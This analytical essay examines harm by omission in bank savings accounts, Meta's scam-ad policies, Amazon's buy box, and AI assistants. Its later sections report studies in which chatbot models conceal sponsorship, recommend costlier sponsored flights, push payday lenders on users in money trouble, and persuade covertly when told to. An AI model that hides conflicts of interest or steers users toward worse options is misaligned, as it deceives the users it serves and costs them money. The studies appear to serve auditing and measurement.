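In a statement after the CFPB sued, Capital One said it had marketed the new account widely, including on national television, and that existing customers could open one in minutes. It also objected to the timing of the suit, which came days before a change of president. The terms of both accounts let the bank change the rate at its discretion, as the CFPB acknowledges, so the bank had not promised anyone a particular rate.

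The advertising counts in the bank's favour, because some customers did find out, though by July 2024 fewer than a quarter of those who held the old account at the launch had opened a new one. But a viewer with "360 Savings" would not learn from a television advertisement for "360 Performance Savings" that she had a different account, and the similar names made that harder to work out.

In savers' private lawsuits, Capital One argued that people who still had the old account had chosen to keep it. It pointed to an email it sent to some of them on December 6, 2024, with the subject line "Earn a higher APY with a new account today" (APY is the yearly interest rate including compounding). Fewer than half of the recipients opened it, and about 1% of those switched accounts, although switching would have earned them nearly eight times as much interest.

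Judge David Novak of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia rejected this argument in a 2025 order, *In re Capital One 360 Savings Account Interest Rate Litigation*. He thought the email looked like a pitch for a new product and didn't tell readers that they had an inferior version of the same product. In his view, the tiny response showed how poor the notice was. He added that he would have seen the case differently if these customers had knowingly stayed.

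Another possible explanation for the response rate is that many people ignore even clear letters from their bank, so some of those who deleted the email might have ignored a good warning too. Both explanations are probably partly right. The bank could have separated their effects in a trial by sending half of these customers the December email and the other half something like the 2017 letter, with the two rates side by side.

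### How much would a warning have saved?

The CFPB alleges that Capital One avoided paying more than $2 billion in interest. That is the interest it would have paid if every holder of the old account had opened a new one, but no warning would have persuaded all of them to do so.

If the baseline is a warning, the harm depends on how many savers would have moved their money. If 5% had, and their balances were typical, the harm would be about $100 million. Among Suntasia's customers who had to act to cancel, the court's letter led 37% to do so, and a similar response here would put the harm at about $740 million. If the baseline is equal rates, the harm is the full $2 billion, because savers would not have had to do anything.

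The second baseline has some merit because the bank could have raised everyone's rate without asking. It already had a unit that converted accounts, the two products were otherwise the same, and no saver had a reason to prefer the lower rate. A reminder makes sense for a subscription because some subscribers want to keep it.

Even so, $2 billion may overstate what savers as a group would have gained. The CFPB alleges that the bank used the new account to attract deposits without paying the same rate to its existing savers. If the bank had had to pay everyone the same rate, it might have offered less than 4.35%. Holders of the new account would then have earned less, offsetting part of the gain to holders of the old one, much as attentive hotel guests lose their subsidy when every guest learns about the extras.

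### The settlements

The CFPB, under new leadership, dropped its suit in February 2025, about six weeks after filing it. The savers' lawsuits continued, and that year Capital One agreed to pay $300 million in compensation, plus $125 million in extra interest for people who still held the old account.

Eighteen state attorneys general opposed the Capital One settlement. In *Attorney General Brown Joins Bipartisan Coalition Opposing Unfair Capital One Settlement*, the Maryland Attorney General's Office said that the average customer had lost more than $717 in interest and would receive less than $54 in direct compensation.

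Novak refused to approve the settlement on November 6, 2025. About three-quarters of the people covered, or four to five million savers, still held the old account. He estimated that they would have earned about 0.8% for less than 16 months, while holders of the new account were earning several times as much. After that, the bank could have paid old-account holders any rate it chose.

He also objected to the notices that told savers about the settlement, which stated that Capital One "has paid a higher rate of interest" on the new account. The statement was true, and the notices met the legal requirements for describing a settlement. But they did not mention that the bank was still paying a higher rate, the fact that would have been worth most to savers. Novak thought a reasonable person would assume that the lawsuit had ended the practice.

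The revised deal puts the full $425 million towards compensation. Capital One must also pay the same rate on both accounts for at least two years. The California Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Bonta Helps Secure $425 Million Capital One Settlement* (2026), estimated the extra interest at $530 million. Equal rates are a more dependable remedy than another email, because they help savers who would not open it.

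Novak approved the revised settlement on April 20, 2026. According to Grieve, in *Why Capital One Settlement Payments Are Delayed*, Novak told the hearing, "I think what they did is wrong," but he also thought savers would be taking a risk by going to trial.

Capital One had not made the payments by late July 2026. They were due to begin that month, but a class member appealed the settlement in June. The settlement's administrator expects the appeal to delay both the compensation and the higher rate, possibly by more than a year.

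The dispute is about how much the savers lost. According to the official settlement website, the $425 million settlement is 38% to 57% of what they could have recovered at trial, which implies a total of roughly $750 million to $1.1 billion. The appellant says it is no more than about 15%, which implies at least $2.8 billion. Her total is close to the nearly $3 billion that California's attorney general says the bank saved. Most such appeals fail, but the two rates can remain different while this one is pending. At the April 2026 rates, a year's delay costs someone with $10,000 in the old account $220, unless they find out and move the money.

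Customers may find it harder to bring a case like this again. On November 18, 2026, Capital One began telling its retail banking customers that it was adding an arbitration clause and a ban on class actions to their agreements. Customers have 30 days to refuse in writing and no easy way to do so online, according to *Capital One Forces Bank Customer Disputes Out of Court and Into Private Arbitration* (Rouzer, 2026), a release from a consumer group that opposes the change. Few people would hire a lawyer to recover $717. If the clause holds, a bank that underpaid millions of savers by similar amounts would face claims only from the few who noticed and thought it worth pursuing alone.

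### Last year's premium

Insurance customers face a similar problem when a policy renews. The insurer sends a notice with the new price, and a customer who does nothing usually pays it. She may not remember what she paid the year before, so a quote of £360 looks much the same whether last year's price was £350 or £250.

The FCA and insurers tested changes to renewal notices in a trial with more than 300,000 home and motor insurance customers (*Encouraging consumers to act at renewal*, 2015). Showing last year's premium next to the new one led 11% to 18% more customers to switch insurer or negotiate a lower price when prices had risen sharply. Simpler wording and information leaflets had little or no effect.

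Those percentages are relative. If 20 customers in 100 would have switched or negotiated anyway, showing the extra figure would raise that to about 22 to 24, and the other 76 or more would still accept the new price. Some may have been content with it, since a higher premium can still be the best available.

The change cost insurers almost nothing because they were already sending the notice and had the figure. It gave customers no information they had not had a year earlier. It had an advantage over a leaflet, probably because it showed the customer the increase on her own policy, in pounds, when she was deciding. Capital One's 2017 letter had also shown two rates side by side and given the difference in dollars.

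## Warnings left out by recommendation and advertising systems

A platform that sells advertising cannot be certain which advertisers are honest, so it uses a classifier, a program trained on past cases, to estimate the probability that each advertiser, seller or post is fraudulent. The platform removes items that score above some threshold and shows the rest. Users never see the scores, so an advertiser with a 70% chance of being a fraud looks the same to them as one with a 1% chance.

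### Setting the threshold

Suppose a platform earns $1,000 from clicks on an ad campaign. If the advertiser is a fraud, users lose $4,000. If the advertiser is honest, it and its customers gain a total of $1,000 after paying for the ads. A platform that cared only about users and honest sellers would remove any campaign with a fraud probability above 20%, because the expected loss would then exceed the expected gain.

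The platform, however, earns $1,000 from either kind of advertiser. A fraud costs it money only later, through complaints, departing users and fines. If *R* is the revenue and *C* is that later cost, showing the campaign is profitable whenever the probability of fraud, *p*, satisfies

$$p<\frac{R}{C}$$

If each fraud costs the platform $2,000, it should remove campaigns that score above 50%. If the cost is $1,050, the threshold rises to 95%. If the cost is below $1,000, the platform makes money even from campaigns that are certain to be fraudulent, so it has no financial reason to remove any.

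A third option is to show a warning label saying that the platform has found signs of fraud. Suppose the label turns away 60% of a fraudster's would-be victims and 30% of an honest seller's customers, and the platform's revenue falls in proportion. The best rule then depends on whose financial gains and losses are counted.

| Whose gains and losses count | Show without a label | Show with a label | Remove |
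|---|---|---|---|
| Users and honest sellers | Below 11% | 11% to 30% | Above 30% |
| A platform that loses $1,050 per fraud | Below 91% | 91% to 97% | Above 97% |
| A platform that must repay victims' $4,000 | Below 14% | 14% to 37% | Above 37% |

The label also helps honest sellers who score between 20% and 30%. They can keep advertising, whereas without the label, the rule that is best for users and sellers would remove every seller who scores above 20%. The platform in the second row has little reason to add a label, because it would lose clicks on honest sellers' ads and gain almost nothing from preventing fraud.

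### Suspected fraudsters at Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is the best-documented case. Reuters reported on Meta's internal documents in November and December 2025, in articles reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and for banned goods and services, including illegal casinos and banned medical products. It estimated that it earned about $7 billion a year from "higher risk" scam ads, those with clear signs of fraud, and showed users 15 billion of them a day, which works out to about an eighth of a cent per showing.

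Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. Likely scammers below that threshold had to pay more to win Meta's ad auctions. Meta called these higher prices "penalty bids" and intended them to make fraud less profitable. Penalty bids can reduce harm at little cost to the platform. For example, if suspected advertisers paid 50% more per ad and bought 40% fewer ads, Meta's revenue from them would fall by only 10%. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue overall. But Meta didn't tell users who still saw these ads that it suspected a scam and had charged the advertiser extra.

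A 95% threshold doesn't prove that Meta put revenue first, because a careful company would also want to be sure before imposing a ban that could ruin an honest business. Other details that Reuters reported are harder to explain as caution. A small advertiser needed at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, while some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. In early 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million over six months. Meta was earning about $3.5 billion from high-risk scam ads every six months. Stone said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

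Meta's staff also expected fines of up to $1 billion and concluded that six months of high-risk scam revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. If fines were the only cost, a platform in this position would have no financial reason to remove scam ads. Meta had removed more than 134 million of them in 2025 by the time of the November report, so it evidently also cared about other losses, such as users and honest advertisers leaving.

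Regulators in Taiwan required platforms to verify every advertiser's identity and, according to Meta's staff, threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta complied after its staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profits there. In Meta's tests in markets with such rules, verification immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29%. However, its systems then showed many of the blocked ads to people in other countries, which moved the harm there and recovered much of the revenue.

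Total revenue from scam ads probably overstates what Meta would lose by removing them, because another advertiser would usually buy the space. But scammers' bids can also raise the price that honest advertisers pay, as Santa Clara County alleges in its *Initial Complaint (Meta Scam Advertisements)* (2026) against Meta. Revenue from scam ads would not include that extra money.

### How much of it was fraud?

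Stone called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true figure was lower, but did not give it. The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads* (2026) reports that Rima Amin, a security policy manager at Meta, later told a London conference that "real scams" might have made up 3% to 4% of revenue in 2024. She said the larger estimate also included ads that were merely suspicious and ads from legitimate businesses that scammers had apparently copied.

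Meta's revenue that year was $164.5 billion, so Amin's range is $4.9 billion to $6.6 billion. That is well below $16 billion but close to the $7 billion in the internal documents. Meta's correction therefore greatly affects how many advertisers the company should label, but has much less bearing on whether it earned billions from fraud.

### New warnings, but not on ads

Meta (2026) announced several new warnings in March. Facebook began testing alerts on friend requests from suspicious accounts, based on signs such as few mutual friends or a profile location in another country. WhatsApp began warning about suspicious requests to link a device, and Messenger extended its warnings about possible scams in chats to more countries. The announcement included no similar warning for advertisements.

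These alerts provide a baseline, as an email about an expired card does for a subscription service. Meta can evidently warn users on uncertain evidence, and a lack of mutual friends is weaker evidence than a high fraud score. The comparison is imperfect because a mistaken alert about a friend request doesn't lose anyone a sale, but it counts against the argument that users can't handle a warning based on probabilities.

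Meta chose to verify the identities of more advertisers. It aims to get 90% of its ad revenue from verified advertisers by the end of 2026, up from 70% in March and 55% in 2024. Google's *Expanding financial advertiser verification across Europe* reports that more than 98% of the ads seen on Google come from verified advertisers, though a share of ads is not directly comparable with a share of revenue. Verification makes it harder for a banned fraudster to return under a new name, but it doesn't show users that a verified advertiser has a high fraud score.

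### Lawsuits and a European finding

Santa Clara County, California, sued Meta on May 11, 2026. The county wants restitution, civil penalties and an order to stop the alleged practices, according to *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution* (2026), a release from BLB&G, one of the county's law firms. The Mountain View Voice reported that Meta disputes the claims and plans to fight them.

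On October 22, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam ads. *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, from the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, describes a claim under the state's deceptive trade practices law, based partly on Meta's assurances that it worked hard to prevent such ads. The state is therefore alleging something closer to a half-truth than a pure omission. *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026) reports that Meta called the suit "unfounded" and pointed to the 159 million scam ads it had removed in a year. That figure doesn't measure how many scam ads Meta continued to show.

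Several private suits against Meta have failed or stalled. A federal judge threw out a case over scam property ads in June (MediaPost, *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads*, 2026). Another dismissed two proposed class actions over share-price frauds that cost investors nearly $30 million, because federal securities law barred the state claims (Law360, *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*). The Consumer Federation of America is contesting Meta's claim to immunity under Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from most liability for what others post (MediaPost, *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads*, 2026). Plaintiffs continue to file new cases, including one that three users brought in September over fraudulent crypto schemes (MediaPost, *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams*, 2026).

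In another case that month, Meta argued that its terms of service do not promise the "impossible task" of keeping every user from ever seeing misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). That is surely true, but a label would only require Meta to share a suspicion it already had.

On December 3, 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The Commission said Meta had not properly assessed the risk of scam ads, detected the fake accounts behind them or given users adequate ways to report them. Smalley (2026), in *European Commission*, quotes the Commission's complaint that the risk "remained largely unchanged" over four annual assessments. In 2025 the Commission had already made preliminary findings against Meta over its reporting tools and researchers'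 access to its data.

Meta rejected the December findings and can still contest them. If the Commission confirms them, it may fine Meta up to 6% of annual revenue, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). The maximum would be about $12 billion, based on 2025 revenue of about $201 billion, well above the $1 billion Meta's staff had expected. Meanwhile, the Commission wants stronger checks on who is behind each ad and easier reporting. Both would help, but neither would tell users what Meta suspects about the ads they see.

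### A cheaper offer further down the page

Shopping sites can harm users by omission without committing fraud. When several sellers offer the same product on Amazon, the site picks one of them for the "buy box", the offer a customer gets if she adds the product to her cart without choosing a seller. For the ProPublica investigation *Amazon Says It Puts Customers First. But Its Pricing Algorithm Doesn't*, Angwin and Mattu (2016) tracked 250 frequently purchased products for several weeks. About three-quarters of the time, the buy box went to Amazon or to a seller that paid for its services, even when others had substantially cheaper offers. A customer who bought all 250 products from the buy box would have paid about $1,400, or nearly 20%, more than the lowest available prices.

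Customers could open a list of all the offers, ranked by "price + shipping". But the ranking left out the cost of shipping for Amazon and the sellers using its delivery service. An $8 tube of glue from one of them with $6 shipping could rank above the same glue at $9 with free shipping.

Amazon replied that nine out of ten items ordered could ship free, because the customer belonged to its Prime programme or had spent enough, and that it had designed the ranking for those orders. The ranking was accurate for those customers, so the $1,400 does not measure what a typical customer lost. The harm fell on people without Prime who placed small orders. Amazon could have calculated their full prices, since it charged them for shipping at checkout.

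### When silence becomes steering

A platform steers a user when it uses what it knows to move her towards the bad option, which leaves her worse off than if it had never calculated a score. Merely omitting a label leaves her no worse off. So leaving a warning off a suspicious ad is silence, while choosing a more expensive offer for the buy box is steering. Ranking offers by a total that leaves out shipping for some sellers is also steering, as well as a half-truth. Sponsored answers from chatbots raise the same question of whether the platform is silent or steering.

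Meta both leaves out warnings and actively contributes to the harm. Its personalization system counts clicks as a sign of interest, even when the ad deceived the user, so someone who clicks on a scam ad is likely to see more of them.

Meta's platform can also go beyond withholding a warning and help a scammer write a misleading ad. A Reuters reporter placed test ads asking whether people wanted a 10% weekly return, an obviously unrealistic offer. Meta's software suggested ten AI-generated variants, one of which began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promised steady income from a "proven system".

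### Arguments against labels

Platforms have a good reason to fear false accusations. If scores are accurate, four in ten advertisers with a 60% score are honest, and they could lose much of their business if labelled as frauds. Amin's account shows how a false accusation could arise, since a real shop may look suspicious when scammers have copied its ads. If her figures are right and Meta had labelled every ad in its wide estimate, most of the revenue from labelled ads would have come from ads that were not proven scams.

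But honest advertisers with high scores already pay more under penalty bids. A label reduces the seller's customers and the platform's revenue, whereas a penalty bid lets the platform keep the extra money from each ad it sells. A label could also give facts instead of a verdict, for example that the advertiser opened its account last week and hasn't verified its identity. Meta has shown users the name and location of political advertisers since it began verifying them in 2018.

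Uncertainty is a better argument against banning an advertiser than against warning users about it. A 60% chance of fraud may be too low to justify closing a business's account, but most people would want to know about it before sending that business $4,000. The platform could check its fraud scores by investigating a random sample of advertisers at each score level and counting how many were frauds.

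An experiment supports the objection that labels make unlabelled items look safe. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, put warnings on some false news headlines and asked people which ones they would consider sharing. People who saw no warnings would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. Those who saw warnings on some headlines would consider sharing 16.1% of the labelled false ones and 36.2% of the unlabelled false ones. Assuming these rates don't depend on how many headlines are labelled, warnings would reduce total sharing of false headlines only if they covered at least 32% of them.

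Meta might not reach that level everywhere. When Singapore police sent it 146 examples of scams, its staff found that only 23% broke its rules. Labels based on the same rules would have missed the other 77%, including offers of fake concert tickets. People may judge ads differently from headlines, and rare labels probably reassure them less than common ones. Still, a platform should test labels on a random group of users and count losses from both labelled and unlabelled ads.

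Pennycook and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they also marked some true headlines as verified, because people no longer took a missing label as a sign of approval. A platform could similarly mark advertisers it had checked, but the checks would have to be rigorous. The reporter who placed the test ads found willing agencies in Meta's own partner directory, where Meta listed them as "trusted experts".

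## AI assistants that withhold what their operator would rather not say

The language model behind a travel site's chatbot receives instructions from the site's operator before every conversation, and customers normally don't see them. The instructions might set the assistant's tone, limit it to the site's own products, or ask it to favour airlines that pay an extra commission. When a customer asks about flights, the model bases its reply on both the instructions and her message. If the reply leaves out something that would have saved her money, the operator may earn more.

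An assistant can hide an option more completely than a web page can. A customer who distrusted Amazon's featured offer could open a list of the others. An assistant condenses a page of options into a sentence or two, and the customer doesn't see the rest.

### Ads below the answer

OpenAI announced on January 16, 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, as Goldman (2026) reported in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*. Testing began in the United States on February 9. By the end of August the ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October the company reported over 100,000 advertisers and 89 countries in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

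According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, people on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan may see ads, while subscribers to the more expensive plans do not. A labelled ad appears below ChatGPT's answer. OpenAI picks it using the current conversation, advertisers' bids and other signals. Separate systems run the ads, and OpenAI says the ads don't influence the answers.

Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) report in *Ads for Agents* that an outside audit found the same layout. The auditors used 91 simulated accounts, and Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that lower-income users were more likely to see ads. But where an ad appears doesn't show whether advertising affects the answer above it. To test that, an auditor would need to compare answers to the same question with and without an advertiser's money at stake.

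If the separation works as OpenAI describes, it removes a reason for answers to favour advertisers. It also means that ChatGPT by default has no access to the ad below its answer, so it can't warn anyone about it. If an ad for a dubious investment got past OpenAI's checks, the answer directly above it could explain how such frauds work without mentioning the ad. A user can share the ad with ChatGPT and ask about it, but she would probably do so only if she was already suspicious. OpenAI holds both the ad and the conversation, so the company has the information that the model lacks.

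The separation covers only OpenAI's own ads. An airline, bank or shop can build an assistant on another company's model and write its own commercial preferences into the instructions.

### A flight at twice the price

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested that arrangement on 23 models from seven families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama. They told each model it was a booking site's assistant and asked it to prioritize airlines that paid the site a commission. They worded the request as a suggestion, so the model was free to put the customer first.

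In the first experiment, the customer wanted a recommendation and the model chose between two flights. The sponsored flight cost about twice as much as the other. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended it more than half the time. The models recommended it more often when the customer seemed well off (64%) than when she seemed poor (49%).

The second experiment measured omissions separately from active promotion, such as recommending the worse flight. The customer had already chosen a cheaper, non-sponsored airline and asked the assistant to book it. Wu and colleagues recorded whether the assistant brought up the sponsored flight anyway. If it did, they used another model, GPT-4o, to judge whether the reply left out the price or the sponsorship. On average, assistants that brought up the sponsored flight left out its price 21% of the time and its sponsorship 65% of the time.

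| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight (first experiment) | Hid its price (second experiment) | Hid its sponsorship (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 0% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 24% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 3% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 0% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 0% | 98% |

Of these five models, the one that promoted sponsors least was also the worst at disclosing them. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, but an operator who picks a model for its low rate of promotion can't assume it will also disclose who is paying.

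Models may hide prices less often than the site's commission because a price belongs in any description of a flight, whereas the commission is a fact about the site. The exceptions were mostly older or weaker models, such as GPT-3.5, which left out the price 92% of the time.

Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight's cost, duration or stopovers, so a test that checked only for lies would have passed every model.

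Brevity doesn't explain the missing disclosures either. GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored flight in 88% of conversations, although the customer had not asked about alternatives, and usually left out the few extra words that would have told her why. Multiplying that 88% by the rate of non-disclosure suggests that about 78% of customers who asked for a different airline would have received an undisclosed sponsored suggestion. This figure is harder to calculate for Claude 4.5 Opus, because the paper's text gives 28% to 50% as the rate at which it raised the sponsored flight, while a table gives 56% to 90%.

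A customer who receives an unprompted suggestion will probably assume that the assistant made it for her benefit, so failing to mention the commission is closer to a half-truth than to a pure omission. It would be a pure omission if she asked to book the expensive sponsored flight and the assistant booked it without mentioning the cheap one. That case is closest to a bank letting a saver keep the wrong account, and none of the seven conflicts of interest that Wu and colleagues describe includes it.

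### Repeating the test

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on twelve models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o had been in the original study. The other ten have open weights: Magistral Small, Granite 4.0 Micro, Phi-4-mini, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.6-35B, Qwen3-VL-8B, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 E4B and gpt-oss-120b.

The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, while the alternative cost $500 to $700. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time, and the two OpenAI models recommended it 53% of the time. When the assistants brought up a sponsored flight that the user hadn't asked about, the open models failed to disclose the sponsorship clearly in 72% of cases and the OpenAI models in 69%.

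The models did not seem to calculate what the site would earn. Maier and colleagues varied the commission and the customer's wealth for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most seven percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by 78 to 80 points. A system that had learned to maximize revenue, like the one that skipped dormant subscribers, would respond to the commission. This model was following the operator's request, and mostly did not recommend the sponsored flight when the customer could not afford it.

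Telling an assistant to be impartial may not make it so, even when the operator wants impartiality. When Maier and colleagues told GPT-4o to act only in the customer's interest, it still recommended the sponsored flight 26% of the time, down from 45%. In the original study, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90% of the time under a similar instruction, and these rates were higher than without the instruction.

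Both studies also tested a harmful product by having a user describe money troubles to an assistant sponsored by payday lenders. GPT-5.1 recommended a lender 71% of the time in the original study, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o did so in all 200 of their trials in the replication. This is a serious case of promotion. The replication counted any reply that named a lender or mentioned payday loans, so it doesn't show how many replies also warned the user about the cost.

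Developers have since replaced many of these models, but the replacements do not necessarily behave better. Larger Claude and Gemini models treated customers much better than smaller ones did, but larger Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models treated them less favourably. The highest rate of sponsored recommendations in the replication, 81%, came from Qwen3.5-9B, released in February 2026.

### Three errors that looked like results

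Maier and colleagues began by rebuilding the experiments from the written description alone. Their first attempt contained three faults, none of which produced an error message.

The first was a limit of 64 tokens (short pieces of text) on the judge's output. One judge model used all 64 tokens for hidden reasoning and returned a blank verdict, which the software recorded as "unclear". The measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, while the original study implied about 65%.

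Similarly, some of the tested models put their answers in a field meant for reasoning, so the software saved empty replies and never judged them. This made the assistants seem to bring up sponsored flights less often than they actually did.

The third fault, the most instructive for studying omissions, was that the judge could read the assistant's private reasoning as well as its reply. The reasoning quoted the operator's instructions, including the words "Sponsoring Partners", so the judge concluded that the assistant had disclosed the sponsorship, even though the customer would never have seen those words. This fault cut the measured rate of concealment to 3%, compared with about 96% in the original study.

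Even with the faults fixed, the result depends on which model does the judging. Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 replies to three judge models. GPT-4o classified 33% as concealing a sponsorship, GPT-4o mini 34%, and gpt-oss-120b only 5%. These shares are lower than the 72% above, apparently because they include replies that never mentioned the sponsored flight. Counting only replies that did, the concealment rate would be above 70% with the strictest judge and about 12% with the most lenient.

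The studies' evidence that assistants recommend sponsored flights is therefore much stronger than their evidence on how often assistants hide the sponsorship. Asking people to read a few hundred of the replies would help, since what matters is whether a customer would understand that someone had paid for the suggestion.

### Asking for a table

Maier and colleagues also tried four short requests that a customer could add to her message. The results for the ten open models were:

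| What the customer added | Sponsored recommendations |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% |

The last request also cut the rate from 53% to zero for the two OpenAI models. But it combined an instruction to draw up a table with one to pick the cheapest flight, and in the open models the second instruction alone produced nearly all of the reduction. The trial doesn't show what effect asking only for a table would have.

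Maier and colleagues conclude that teaching people to make such requests is the strongest remedy they measured. It certainly takes few resources, but it protects only customers who suspect a problem. Few British bank customers, for example, signed up for overdraft alerts when they had to request them. A table also can't include a flight that the operator never gave the assistant.

### How rarely people notice

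The flight experiments had no real customers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people who regularly read e-books to choose one to receive. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Some participants used a search page and others a chatbot running on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235B, Gemini 3 Pro or DeepSeek v3.2.

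| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

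The accuracy figure is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias was given a zero, and most people scored zero. Only 22% of those who talked to the persuasive chatbot reported any steering, although those who did usually named the right books.

These results separate the harm of a missing label from the harm of persuasion. Telling the chatbot to persuade raised the share of sponsored choices by 34 points. Adding the warning and labels lowered it by less than six, a difference that could be chance. Compared with a chatbot that discloses its sponsorship, then, the omission accounts for little of the effect, and a platform that labelled its suggestions could still steer people almost as successfully.

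Based on the same numbers, operators seem to have less reason to hide a sponsorship than a renewal date. A renewal reminder may end a subscription, but a sponsorship label here barely reduced sales, while an instruction to be secretive reduced them a lot. An operator that cared only about sales would choose the open sales pitch, but one worried about complaints might prefer the secretive version, whose rate was still nearly double that of the search page.

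The participants may not have lost much. Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average than the rest. Participants in every group were about equally likely to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. After learning which books the chatbot had promoted, about five percentage points fewer of those it had tried to persuade wanted to keep theirs. Paying twice as much for a flight would be a clearer loss, and perhaps a more noticeable one.

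Participants who used a chatbot were also more satisfied than those who used search. That matters because developers train models partly on what users prefer. Someone who never learns about a cheaper option has no reason to rate the answer badly, so training on her approval can't teach the model to mention it. Training might even teach the model to leave it out, if people prefer a confident suggestion to one with a caveat about commission.

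### Comparing the pitch with a plain message

A travel company would probably check its own assistant by looking at bookings, which rise both when the assistant finds customers a better trip and when it talks them into a worse one. Liu (2026) points this out in *TourMart* and proposes a different measurement.

The method compares a message the assistant writes knowing that it earns commission with a template that gives only the facts about the same trip. A simulated traveller reads each message and rates how well the trip seems to fit, how trustworthy and risky it looks, and how urgent the decision feels. A fixed formula combines those ratings with the trip's value and price to decide whether the traveller accepts. One setting controls how much the message counts, and another caps its influence in proportion to the traveller's budget. Everything except the message stays the same, so any difference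 in acceptance comes from the wording.

Liu tried this on 143 pairs. When a Qwen model played the traveller, the commission-aware message produced 7.7 more acceptances per 100 pairs than the plain one. With a Llama model, the difference was 3.5, or 3.0 in a longer run of 270 pairs. Liu selected trips that travellers were close to accepting or refusing, where wording can change the decision, so the effect on all bookings would be smaller. It is still unknown whether real travellers respond as the simulated ones do.

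The plain message is a baseline in the sense used for harm by omission, but only for measuring the effect of the sales talk. Both messages describe the same trip, so comparing them can't reveal a cheaper one that neither mentions. An operator could adapt the method by adding the best available alternative to the plain message and counting how many travellers then choose it.

### Labels that get lost on the way

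Some assistants also get information from outside tools, such as a shopping search run by another company. Many connect to these tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. In November 2026 Pouryousef and colleagues reached 101,363 public servers that offer such tools and found evidence of advertising on only 579 of them.

Where ads did appear, disclosure was poor. Of 6,499 ads the tools returned, 9.3% had an explicit "sponsored" label, and 42.2% had none of the five kinds of disclosure the researchers looked for, which included the advertiser's name and the reason for showing the ad. The companies that run the tools have a motive to leave out the label, because in other experiments that Pouryousef and colleagues cite, AI agents were less likely to choose an item labeled "Sponsored".

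When a tool sends no label, the assistant may have nothing to pass on, and the company behind the tool is responsible for the omission. Even if the tool does send a label, the model can leave it out of its answer because the label is just text. Pouryousef and colleagues did not measure how often that happens. If models dropped the label as often as the assistants in the flight experiment hid a sponsorship, about 3% of these ads would reach users with a label. Pouryousef's team proposes that each ad carry a standard note that the user's app can display regardless of what the model writes.

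Users might overlook a disclosure. Pouryousef and colleagues summarize *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), a study of ads embedded in chatbot answers, in which people often failed to recognize the ads even when the answer disclosed them.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

The company that trains a model can limit what operators do with it. OpenAI's public Model Spec, revised on October 29, 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the revision, which organizes the guidance around five values: honesty and transparency, care, human agency, minimizing harm, and faithfulness to what people intend.

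OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers (the operators here) direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

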